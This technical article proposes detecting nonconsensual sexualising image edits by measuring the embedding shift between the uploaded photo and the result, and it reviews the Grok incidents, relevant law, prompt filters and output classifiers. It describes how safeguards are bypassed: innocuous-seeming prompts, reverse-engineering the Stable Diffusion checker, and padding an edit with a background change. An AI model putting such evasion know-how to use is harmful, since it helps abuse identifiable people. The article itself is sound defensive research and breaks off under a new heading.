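# Blocking harmful image edits by the direction and size of the change in representation space

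## How image editors work and what a sexualising edit is

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns a changed photograph, such as the same street at night or the same person in a different coat. The same software can turn an ordinary picture of a person into a sexualised one. Most safeguards check the wording of the instruction or the finished picture. An alternative is to compare the picture's internal representations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from an image, before and after the edit, and measure the size and direction of the change. The question is whether this measurement can detect or prevent harmful edits.

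A sexualising edit makes a depicted person nude, more exposed or sexually posed. It is nonconsensual when that person has not agreed to it. Nudification is the narrower case in which the editor replaces a clothed body with a nude one and keeps the person recognisable. The original image doesn't show the body under the clothes, so the editor generates a plausible one, but the victim is still identifiable because the face is real.

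*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the history of sexualising edits from December 2017, when Reddit users made nude pictures of celebrities with a face-swap model. The early tools required technical skill and gave uneven results, while current ones need a single photograph and a few minutes.

### The Grok edits on X

Grok is the chatbot inside X, Elon Musk's social network. Its developer, formerly xAI, now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok offered image generation and editing to all users from December 2025, according to a Virginia complaint described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could publicly reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and the result appeared in the same thread. By January, Grok's sexualised images had caused an international backlash, and Malaysia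 and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the best-known estimate of the scale. It analysed a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million Grok images. From this sample it extrapolated that users had made and posted some 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). X restricted Grok's image features to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing.

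*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) is the most careful count so far of the intimate images Grok made of real people after those limits. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers used ten research accounts to retrieve Grok's public replies at random times, and gathered 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 of those still had retrievable pictures. The researchers ran Qwen3.5, an open vision-language model, on the text and the before-and-after pictures of each of these conversations. It flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One human annotator reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. The researchers used only one annotator to limit exposure to the material. In 57 of the confirmed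 cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

Both steps of the count can introduce errors. The annotator rejected 42% of what Qwen3.5 had flagged, so even a strong model given both pictures and the whole conversation raised many false alarms. The count may also be too low. When Fontana and colleagues checked Qwen3.5 against three annotators on 200 conversations, half flagged and half not, it missed very few true cases. But the 100 unflagged conversations represented about 47,000, so a single miss among them would correspond to several hundred in the full set.

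The figures do not show whether X's January measures reduced sexualising edits. The earlier estimate, roughly two thirds of all Grok images, counts sexualised images, while the 3% counts conversations with an explicit request about a real person, and Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits. Their count does show that the edits continued throughout the five-week window, after X had announced measures against them. Of the 839 users, 170 made repeat requests, and they accounted for 56% of the cases.

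The kinds of edit matter more than the total when designing a detector. The categories below overlap, and three quarters of the conversations involved at least two.

| Kind of change | Share of confirmed conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removal of clothing or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
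| Pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| Material or transparency of clothing | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body parts | 10.3% |
| Cut or structure of a garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Facial features or expression | 5.1% |

More than half of the conversations involved no removal of clothing, and the category that includes removal also covers garments that are merely opened, so nudification in the strict sense is a minority of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues conclude that keyword lists and nudity detectors will miss much of the abuse, because a change of outfit or pose can look innocuous unless one considers whose photograph was edited and what it showed before. This is the main practical reason to look at the change itself.

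Most conversations (85.9%) had a single target, and 80.9% of the targets were feminine-presenting. Private individuals made up 22.7%, but this figure is rough because Qwen3.5 classified people's public role correctly only 52% of the time.

On 12 June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit images of prominent women still on Grok's platform. Two days later, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that users could still make such images. But he linked to the same WIRED investigation, whose headline is about hosting. Images still online in June may have been made in January, so these reports are weaker evidence of continued generation than the headlines suggest.

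On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the AI subsidiary under their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards, marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users, and made misleading statements in January about their fixes while the standalone Grok app and website still produced the images. Oregon alleges, among other things, that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before release and lacked adequate filtering of prompts and outputs. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and that Oregon law allows up to $25,000. The courts have not ruled on any of these allegations.

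In its reply, SpaceX blames users who worked to circumvent its protections. The company told Silverman that its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after", but it mentions no check on how the result differs from the uploaded photograph.

### What the law counts as an intimate image

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the main relevant federal statute in the United States. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", which is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual that someone made or altered with technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

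The first is exposed anatomy. The Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from an earlier provision, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which lists uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and the post-pubescent female nipple. The definition also covers certain depictions of sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. The second is an identifiable person, someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark, appears with the depiction.

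When the victim is an adult, the offence also requires that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publication causes harm or the publisher intended it to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. For images of minors, the prosecution must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor or to arouse sexual desire. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

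The Act is narrow compared with the categories in the table. A swimsuit, a costume or a suggestive pose exposes none of the anatomy the Act lists, so much of what Grok's users requested probably falls outside its definition. The forgery offence also covers publishing an image but not making one. An operator that wants to stop sexualising edits in general therefore needs a much broader rule of its own.

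According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the European Union's AI Act has, since 2 December 2026, prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A system's provider is liable only if such images are the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. The second condition can cover a general-purpose editor that was not built for nudification. Another firm, Cooley, summarises the prohibited material as realistic depictions of a person's "intimate parts", so the European threshold also seems to be the depiction of anatomy, not sexualisation more broadly.

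The ban creates a demand for technical safeguards but does not prescribe one. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards providers may use. Enforcement is also difficult. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Safeguards inside an editor do not help when its operator is in the business of making nudified images. In the United States, several state laws criminalise the creation of such images, but Ding and colleagues point out that these laws do not consistently define who counts as the creator in the chain from model developer to user.

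### From photograph to latent and back

Most open image editors are latent diffusion models. Robin Rombach and colleagues published this design in 2022, and it became widespread with Stable Diffusion. These models edit an image in three stages.

An encoder network first compresses the photograph into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers from which a matching decoder can rebuild the picture with little visible loss. The original Stable Diffusion converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each (16,384 numbers). The grid keeps the picture's layout, so the top left of the latent corresponds to the top left of the photograph.

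In the second stage the model generates a new latent by removing noise. The network acquires this ability in training, where developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε in varying proportions:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and αₜ runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives zₜ and t, usually with a caption or instruction, and learns to predict ε. To generate a picture, the software starts from random noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats, typically for tens of steps. Coarse structure such as pose and composition tends to settle in the early steps, and fine texture in the later ones. Many newer models use the same loop but predict a velocity, the direction from the clean latent towards the noise, instead of the noise.

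At every step one can solve the equation above for z₀ and so obtain the model's current estimate of the finished latent:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. This estimate is blurry at first and sharpens as the steps proceed. It means that a rough version of the output exists well before the output does.

The third stage is the decoder, which turns the final latent back into pixels.

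The instruction enters through a text encoder, a network that converts the words into a series of vectors. The denoising network combines these with the image at each step through attention, an operation that lets each part of the image draw on each word. Left at that, models tend to follow instructions loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed. The software runs the network twice at each step, once with the instruction c and once with an empty instruction ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

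ε̃ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction under the instruction. Larger values move the prediction further in the same direction. If one coordinate of the prediction is 0.2 without the instruction and 0.3 with it, a weight of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. The term in square brackets is a vector representing the instruction's contribution at that step, so guidance already works by taking a direction of change and choosing its size.

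An editor has a second condition, the uploaded photograph, or reference image. InstructPix2Pix, an influential editor that Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros published in 2023, stacks the latent of the photograph on top of the noisy latent as additional input channels. It also splits the guidance in two, with p for the photograph:

ε̃ = ε(zₜ, ∅, ∅) + s₁ · [ε(zₜ, p, ∅) − ε(zₜ, ∅, ∅)] + s₂ · [ε(zₜ, p, c) − ε(zₜ, p, ∅)]

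The weight s₁ controls how closely the result keeps to the photograph, and s₂ controls how strongly it follows the instruction. The last bracketed term isolates the effect of the instruction on this photograph.

Current editors more often feed in the reference image as extra tokens, each of which is a small patch of the latent written as one vector. In FLUX.1 Kontext, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in 2025, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens. The software puts the tokens of the reference image and the emerging picture into one sequence, with position labels to distinguish them. The network's attention layers then let every patch of the new picture use information from every patch of the old one, which is how a face can stay the same when the background changes. Some editors, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, also pass the photograph through a vision-language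 model, which produces vectors that describe its content, while the latent records its appearance.

Running the network two or three times per step is slow, so some developers train it to reproduce the guided result in a single pass, as Black Forest Labs did for the open-weight version of Kontext. A safeguard that needs the difference between the separate predictions then has to run the network additional times. Not all editors remove noise from a latent, either. xAI described Aurora, the image model it added to Grok in December 2024, as autoregressive, which means that it generates an image token by token, much as a language model writes text. Such a model has internal states but no denoising steps to inspect. A safeguard can still compare the uploaded photograph with the finished picture, whichever editor produced it.

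### Embeddings and the arithmetic of a change

That comparison requires a representation in which the distance between two images reflects what they depict. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole image or text, can provide this. Pixels do not, and latents do so only in part, because shifting a person slightly to the left changes many of the latent's numbers but almost none of the content. The standard embedding model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. One common version uses 768 numbers per image.

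Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding had only two numbers, the first rising with the amount of exposed skin and the second with the amount of outdoor scenery. A photograph of a clothed person in a room has the embedding a = (1, 2). After an edit the picture has the embedding b = (4, 6). The edit shift is the difference, output minus input, taken number by number:

d = b − a = (4 − 1, 6 − 2) = (3, 4)

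Its length follows from Pythagoras: ‖d‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is the size of the change, of whatever kind.

To find out how much of the change concerns exposure, one needs a concept direction, a vector along which the concept increases. In this toy space it is u = (1, 0). The projection of d on u is the part of the shift that lies along u. One multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the products, and divides by the length of u:

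d · u / ‖u‖ = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 1 = 3

Cosine similarity also divides by the length of d, which gives 3 / 5 = 0.6. It compares only directions and ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Other edits of the same photograph show that one of the three quantities can be high while another is low.

| Edit | Shift | Length | Projection on u | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
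| More exposed skin, and moved outdoors | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Moved outdoors, clothing unchanged | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeves slightly shorter | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A coat added | (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Length alone cannot separate the first edit from the second. Cosine similarity alone ranks the shorter sleeves as the most suspicious of the four edits, although that edit changes very little. The projection depends on both direction and size, and its sign distinguishes undressing from dressing.

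Comparing the two pictures' embeddings with each other, instead of comparing their difference with a concept, can also mislead. The cosine similarity between a and b is 16 / √260, or about 0.99, which would make the first edit look as if it had changed almost nothing. Software usually rescales CLIP embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. The length of the shift then depends only on the angle between the two embeddings, because ‖b − a‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), and it can never exceed 2. Thresholds chosen for unscaled embeddings therefore do not carry over to rescaled ones, or vice versa.

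Real embeddings also have no labelled axes. None of CLIP's 768 numbers represents exposed skin by itself. A concept like that is spread over many of them, so we have to estimate its direction from examples, and the estimate also includes whatever else those examples have in common.

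## What prompt filters and output classifiers catch and miss

The operator of an image editor can check a request before generation, when it has the instruction and the uploaded photograph, and again afterwards, when it also has the result. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for protecting personal photographs, states that all major commercial editors moderate requests before generation. SpaceX says it also checks Grok's outputs.

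### Screening the request

A prompt filter checks only the instruction, using a list of banned words or a text classifier. It takes little compute, because the model generates no image for a blocked request, and it catches blunt requests. But innocuous wording can produce a sexual picture. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), where participants searched for such prompts, text classifiers flagged only 21.4% of the unsafe prompts behind sexual images, while image classifiers flagged 99.5% of the unsafe pictures. The participants were looking for wording that seems safe, so a text filter should do better on ordinary traffic.

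Whether an edit is harmful depends on the photograph as well as the wording of the instruction. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes editing tasks in which the picture and the instruction each look harmless but produce something harmful together. GPT-5 returned a harmful result in 29.0% of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6%. These figures cover seven categories of harm, and both models did comparatively well on sexual content.

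*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight deployed editors give to the instruction and to the photograph. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, has 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 risk categories. Each image is paired with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions are neutral (such as improving the quality), three reduce risk (such as blurring sensitive details), and three ask for unsafe content. Because every image gets the same instructions, any difference in how editors respond to safe and unsafe images must come from the images.

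The researchers ran all the pairs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, and Alibaba's Qwen editor. They ran Qwen both through its commercial interface and as open weights on their own machines. The table gives the share of requests each system blocked.

| Uploaded image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, commercial | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
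| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

Whether Gemini and GPT refuse an edit depends largely on the instruction. When the instruction is unsafe, the safety of the photograph changes the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point. Single words may account for some of this. GPT refused one unsafe instruction every time and accepted another in 33% of cases, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two texts identical scores. The local copy of Qwen blocked nothing, so any filtering in the commercial version comes from the software around the model.

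Sexual content is the exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini accepted 65.2% of requests on safe images and 24.4% on unsafe ones, while GPT accepted 60.4% and 14.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the maturity of classifiers for sexual imagery. However, the filtering also blocks protective edits. A third of the requests on the unsafe images asked the editor to blur or tone something down, so GPT, which accepted 14.8% overall, must have refused more than half of these protective requests even if it accepted nothing else.

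The systems reacted to nudity already in the upload, so this sensitivity also offers little protection against nudification, which starts with an ordinary picture of a clothed person. EditSafetyBench does not directly measure how often editors carry out sexualising edits, because its unsafe instructions are generic enough to fit any image and the researchers recorded only whether a system accepted a request. The models date from 2025, and their operators may have changed the filters since.

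### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker decides

An output classifier judges the finished image without comparing it with the input. The best-documented early example is the safety checker that accompanied Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its developers published the code but gave the forbidden concepts only as embeddings, without the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the checker operates and recovered most of the words by running long word lists through CLIP's text encoder to find matching embeddings.

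The checker first passes the generated picture through CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding e of 768 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity between e and each of 17 fixed text embeddings c₁ to c₁₇, for terms such as "sexual", "nude" and "naked breast". Each has its own threshold τ. The software blacks out the picture if, for any one of the 17,

cos(e, cᵢ) > τᵢ − δ

The thresholds range from 0.18, for "sexual", to 0.22. They are low because CLIP places images and texts in different regions of the space, so even a picture and its own caption have a modest cosine similarity. The adjustment δ is normally 0, but it rises to 0.01, making the filter stricter, when the picture is close to one of three further concepts that describe children. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", whose threshold is 0.19, would normally pass, but the checker would block it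 if it were also close to one of those three concepts.

The margins are small, since a cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees and a difference of 0.01 to little more than half a degree. Associations unrelated to nudity can thus push a harmless picture over the threshold. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15, none of them explicit. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The checker also flagged some abstract images as close to "nude". The swimsuit test also suggests that the checker normally lets swimwear through, which matters for editing.

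The safety checker already measures in representation space, using the same embeddings and cosine similarity as the proposals for measuring edits. It tests whether the output's embedding is too close to a forbidden concept, while an edit-shift score measures how far and in which direction the embedding has moved from the input to the output.

### Body parts, artworks and written policies

Later output classifiers look for more specific evidence. NudeNet, an open-source detector, draws a box around each body part it finds, labels it, for example as an exposed or covered breast, and gives a confidence score. The operator chooses which labels block an image. These labels are closer to the lists of anatomy in the law than a single score for "nude", and they show the operator why the software blocked a picture. In *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, NudeNet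 still missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of the unsafe images, and the Stable Diffusion checker missed up to 6%.

A vision-language judge is a general model that takes an image and a written question or policy and answers in words. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared such judges with older classifiers using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught. A perfect classifier scores 1. On sexual images, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 0.847, the Stable Diffusion checker 0.785 and NudeNet 0.624. By 2026, a judge trained for safety had reached 0.890 on the same benchmark's sexual images.

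Scores of this kind depend on what the testers count as unsafe, and testers disagree about nude art. The older classifiers in *UnsafeBench* often passed AI-generated nudity in an artistic style, which the benchmark counts as a miss. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) instead treated all artistic nudity as safe, so they counted a flagged painting as a false alarm. They tested three classifiers that label the image as a whole, including a version of NudeNet that does not locate body parts. Their contemporary artworks were 143 pieces that social media platforms had already censored.

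| Classifier | Censored contemporary art flagged | Nudes from WikiArt flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (whole image) | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, made by the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art but also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity. The WikiArt figures are a better guide to art in general, because a platform had already acted against every contemporary work. About two thirds of the contemporary works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. This may help explain why the classifiers did so much worse on them, since a photograph has no painted surface to indicate that it is art.

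A judge that reads a policy could in principle follow whichever rule its operator sets. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with SafeEditBench. They took nine kinds of harmful images and had an image editor remove only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This gave 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures, which human annotators labelled under five policies. All the images are safe under the most permissive policy, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss.

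The judges did poorly. LlavaGuard-7B, a model built for image moderation, averaged 44.2 out of 100 across the five policies, below the 48.7 of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under a policy that permits sexually suggestive images, no judge scored above 24. These are small models, and larger ones may follow a policy better. The judges also saw only one picture at a time, although SafeEditBench consists of before-and-after pairs and an editor's operator would have both images.

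### Where assistants draw the line

On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a small test by its reporter Johana Bhuiyan, which SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes. She gave four AI assistants an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed it. Gemini refused at first but uncovered the woman's hair when Bhuiyan asked for a more "western" look (also reported in Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). Claude, which does not edit images, said it would not make the edit even if it could. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

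ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, whereas taking off a dress exposes the body. Grok then offered a "less explicit version" that might replace the dress with underwear, which would itself be a sexualising edit.

A handful of requests is too few to show how often these systems comply, and a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of how its filters work. Still, the pattern fits the written rules. X's announcement in January was about "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and the American statute lists parts of the body. Both depend on exposed skin or anatomy, regardless of what the woman in the photograph had chosen to cover.

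SmarterArticles cites a WIRED review of 500 Grok images from early January, which found that users had added or removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing in about 5% of them. In November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued the companies behind Grok and X over images that allegedly showed her in bikinis and lingerie and without her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges in her complaint that the removal of the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization". The court has not ruled on her allegations.

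Some tools routinely remove the hijab. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image-generation and headshot services. Twenty-two of them replaced the hijab with generated hair. An output classifier has nothing to flag in a portrait of a woman with visible hair, because the removal is apparent only when the portrait is compared with the original photograph.

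Even if an operator compares the original and edited images, it still has to decide which changes count as harmful and collect examples of them. If it derives its concept direction from nude and clothed bodies, removing a headscarf may produce little change along that direction.

### Four edits and two kinds of output

The operator of an image editor should block a request to undress a clothed colleague in a photograph, or to put a clothed colleague in a bikini without her agreement. The operator should allow a user to brighten a holiday photograph of a friend in a bikini, and a museum employee to remove scratches from a scanned nude.

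The table applies two possible rules for an output classifier to these edits.

| Edit | Before | After | Right decision | Rule: block nudity | Rule: block nudity and swimwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed photo stripped | Clothed | Nude | Block | Blocks | Blocks |
| Beach photo brightened | Swimwear | Swimwear | Allow | Allows | Blocks, wrongly |
| Nude artwork restored | Nude | Nude | Allow | Blocks, wrongly | Blocks, wrongly |
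| Clothed photo put in swimwear | Clothed | Swimwear | Block | Allows, wrongly | Blocks |

Each rule gets two of the four edits wrong, and no other rule based only on how much the output exposes can do better. Two of the edits end in swimwear and two in nudity, and in each pair, one should be allowed and the other blocked. Such a rule makes the same decision for both edits in a pair, so it gets one of them wrong.

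The toy embedding in the previous section shows why. An edit there moved a picture of a clothed person indoors from (1, 2) to (4, 6) by adding exposed skin and an outdoor setting. Brightening a beach photograph that starts at (4, 6) leaves it there or very close. An output classifier receives (4, 6) both times and must return the same result, even though the first edit shifted the image by (3, 4) and the second by roughly (0, 0).

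An output classifier can partly separate the two nudes by learning to tell a painting from a photograph. The results of Riccio and colleagues suggest that this works for many older paintings and much less well for photographic art. The swimwear edits lack that cue, because both results are ordinary beach photographs. A better output classifier would not help, because the information that separates them is in the input. The swimwear edits also matter more in practice, since more revealing clothing was the most common kind of change in the Grok conversations.

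Comparing the output with the input also misses some harms. The comparison cannot establish consent, so it would give the same result for a woman who edits a photo to put herself in a bikini and a stranger who does it to her. It would also allow a request to sharpen a stolen intimate photograph. Yang and colleagues call the right response to neutral edits of unsafe images debatable, since the content already exists but a better copy may help it spread. An operator must block sexual images of children, however, whether or not the edit changed anything. A comparison can therefore supplement an output classifier but not replace it.

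### Giving a judge both pictures

An operator could instead give a vision-language judge the original photograph, the edited one and the instruction, and ask whether the edit sexualised the person. Such a judge could separate all four edits without measuring a direction in representation space.

*UniSAFE* already uses judges this way for its editing tasks, giving three models both the original and the edited image, although the instructions still based the verdict on the edited one. On a sample of responses, the models' average severity ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with the average ratings of three humans. The sample included other tasks besides editing, and every test case was meant to provoke a harmful result, so the correlation is little evidence of how often the judges would raise false alarms on everyday requests.

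Fontana and colleagues' count of Grok's intimate images, in which the judge also had both pictures, is closer to real use. Their annotator rejected 42% of the judge's flags. Those rejected flags amount to only about 2.3% of the roughly 48,500 conversations without a confirmed case, which is the false-positive rate, or the share of harmless requests that a detector would block. On a service where one edit in a thousand is abusive, the same rate would produce about 23 false alarms for every real case. The judge was looking for explicit requests about real people, a narrower target than sexualising edits in general, so its error rate as a live filter could differ.

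The other objection to using a judge is the time and cost. In the *UnsafeBench* tests, GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. Judges have become much cheaper since 2024, but reading two pictures and writing an answer still takes more computation than encoding both with CLIP and subtracting. A judge also needs a finished picture, or at least a recognisable one, whereas some detectors work on the model's internal state while it is still generating. Because a judge has access to the same two pictures, measuring the shift is worthwhile only if it is faster, cheaper or makes fewer errors.

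## Measuring an edit by the direction and size of its shift

A detector that measures the shift needs an image encoder, a concept direction and a way to test whether the person is still recognisable. Suitable encoders already exist, so no new model has to be trained. After the encoders process the original and edited images, the detector needs only a few thousand more multiplications and additions.

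### The parts of the detector

Let f be an image encoder such as CLIP, x the uploaded photograph and y the edited result. The edit shift is

d = f(y) − f(x)

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2023) define the direction of an edit the same way in *Visual Instruction Inversion*. They use it to make an editor copy the edit shown in a before-and-after example, and they average the shifts when they have several examples.

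The concept direction comes from a similar average. The operator collects n matched pairs, each with a safe picture aᵢ and an unsafe picture bᵢ that are otherwise as alike as possible, and computes

m = (1/n) · Σ [f(bᵢ) − f(aᵢ)]

u = m / ‖m‖

Dividing m by its length gives u a length of 1. Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary from pair to pair and keep those that recur, including unwanted ones. If the nude pictures in the set are also better lit than the clothed ones, u will point partly towards better lighting. The average is also of little use unless the individual pairs shift in roughly the same direction, which has to be measured.

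Matched pairs are hard to find, so researchers make them with image editors. For *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) started from unsafe images and used FLUX.1 Kontext to change only the offending part. An automated check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand, leaving 1,510 pairs. They edited only from unsafe to safe because an unsafe image usually has one offending feature, while a safe image can become unsafe in many ways. Piao and colleagues wanted to edit in both directions for SafeEditBench, but their editor, Google's Nano Banana, refuses to generate explicit harmful content.

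This one-way editing could bias the direction. In such a set, all of the safe pictures and none of the unsafe ones have been edited, so u may also point from edited pictures towards unedited ones. This would lower the score of a real sexualising edit, which moves the opposite way, from an unedited upload to an edited result.

Generating both pictures of a pair avoids that problem. *D-Scope* (2026), a method for finding interpretable features inside an image generator, uses paired nude and non-nude prompts for 40 scenes. Human annotators labelled what each image showed, because generators do not always follow the prompt. The test set also includes 40 harmless images that a nudity detector might easily flag, such as swimwear, sports clothing, and close-ups of faces and bare limbs. For an image editor, however, swimwear is harmless only if the uploaded image already showed it. An operator that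 wants to catch edits from everyday clothes to swimwear needs pairs that show that change.

With d and u in hand, the edit-shift score is the projection

s = d · u

and the size of the edit is ‖d‖. Neither number shows whether the person is still recognisable, so the detector also needs a face encoder g, a network that gives two photographs of the same face similar embeddings. Recognisability is then

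r = cos(g(x), g(y))

In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) use the face encoder ArcFace for this purpose. When they ran nudifying edits on ordinary synthetic photographs, the average similarity was between 0.55 and 0.60, so a sensible threshold lies well below 1. A face encoder will miss a person whom others could identify by a tattoo or birthmark, and American law also counts such marks as identifying.

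The following rule combines the measurements, with thresholds τ for the score, ρ for the face and κ for the share of the shift that lies along u.

| Score | Face | Share of the shift along u | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s < τ | any | any | Leave the decision to the output classifier |
| s ≥ τ | r < ρ | any | Leave the decision to the output classifier |
| s ≥ τ | r ≥ ρ | s / ‖d‖ ≥ κ | Block |
| s ≥ τ | r ≥ ρ | s / ‖d‖ < κ | Have a vision-language judge compare both pictures |

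The ratio s / ‖d‖ is the cosine similarity between d and u. It matters because a large edit can have a high score by accident. In a space of 768 dimensions, a shift of length L in a random direction typically has a projection of L / √768, or about 0.036 L, on any fixed direction. Real shifts are not random, so the operator would have to set κ from a sample of harmless edits. If the rule allowed every edit with a low ratio, a user could evade it by asking for a new background along with the undressing, which lengthens d and may leave s unchanged. The rule therefore sends low-ratio edits to a slower judge.

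The rule assumes that the uploaded photograph shows the victim as they really appeared. This fails for the older face-swap deepfake, which puts the victim's face on an existing pornographic picture. If that picture is the input, the edit does not change the exposure, so s stays near 0, and r is low because the face is new. To catch this, an editor that accepts several reference images would have to compare the result with the photograph the face came from.

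### From a training loss to a measure of editing

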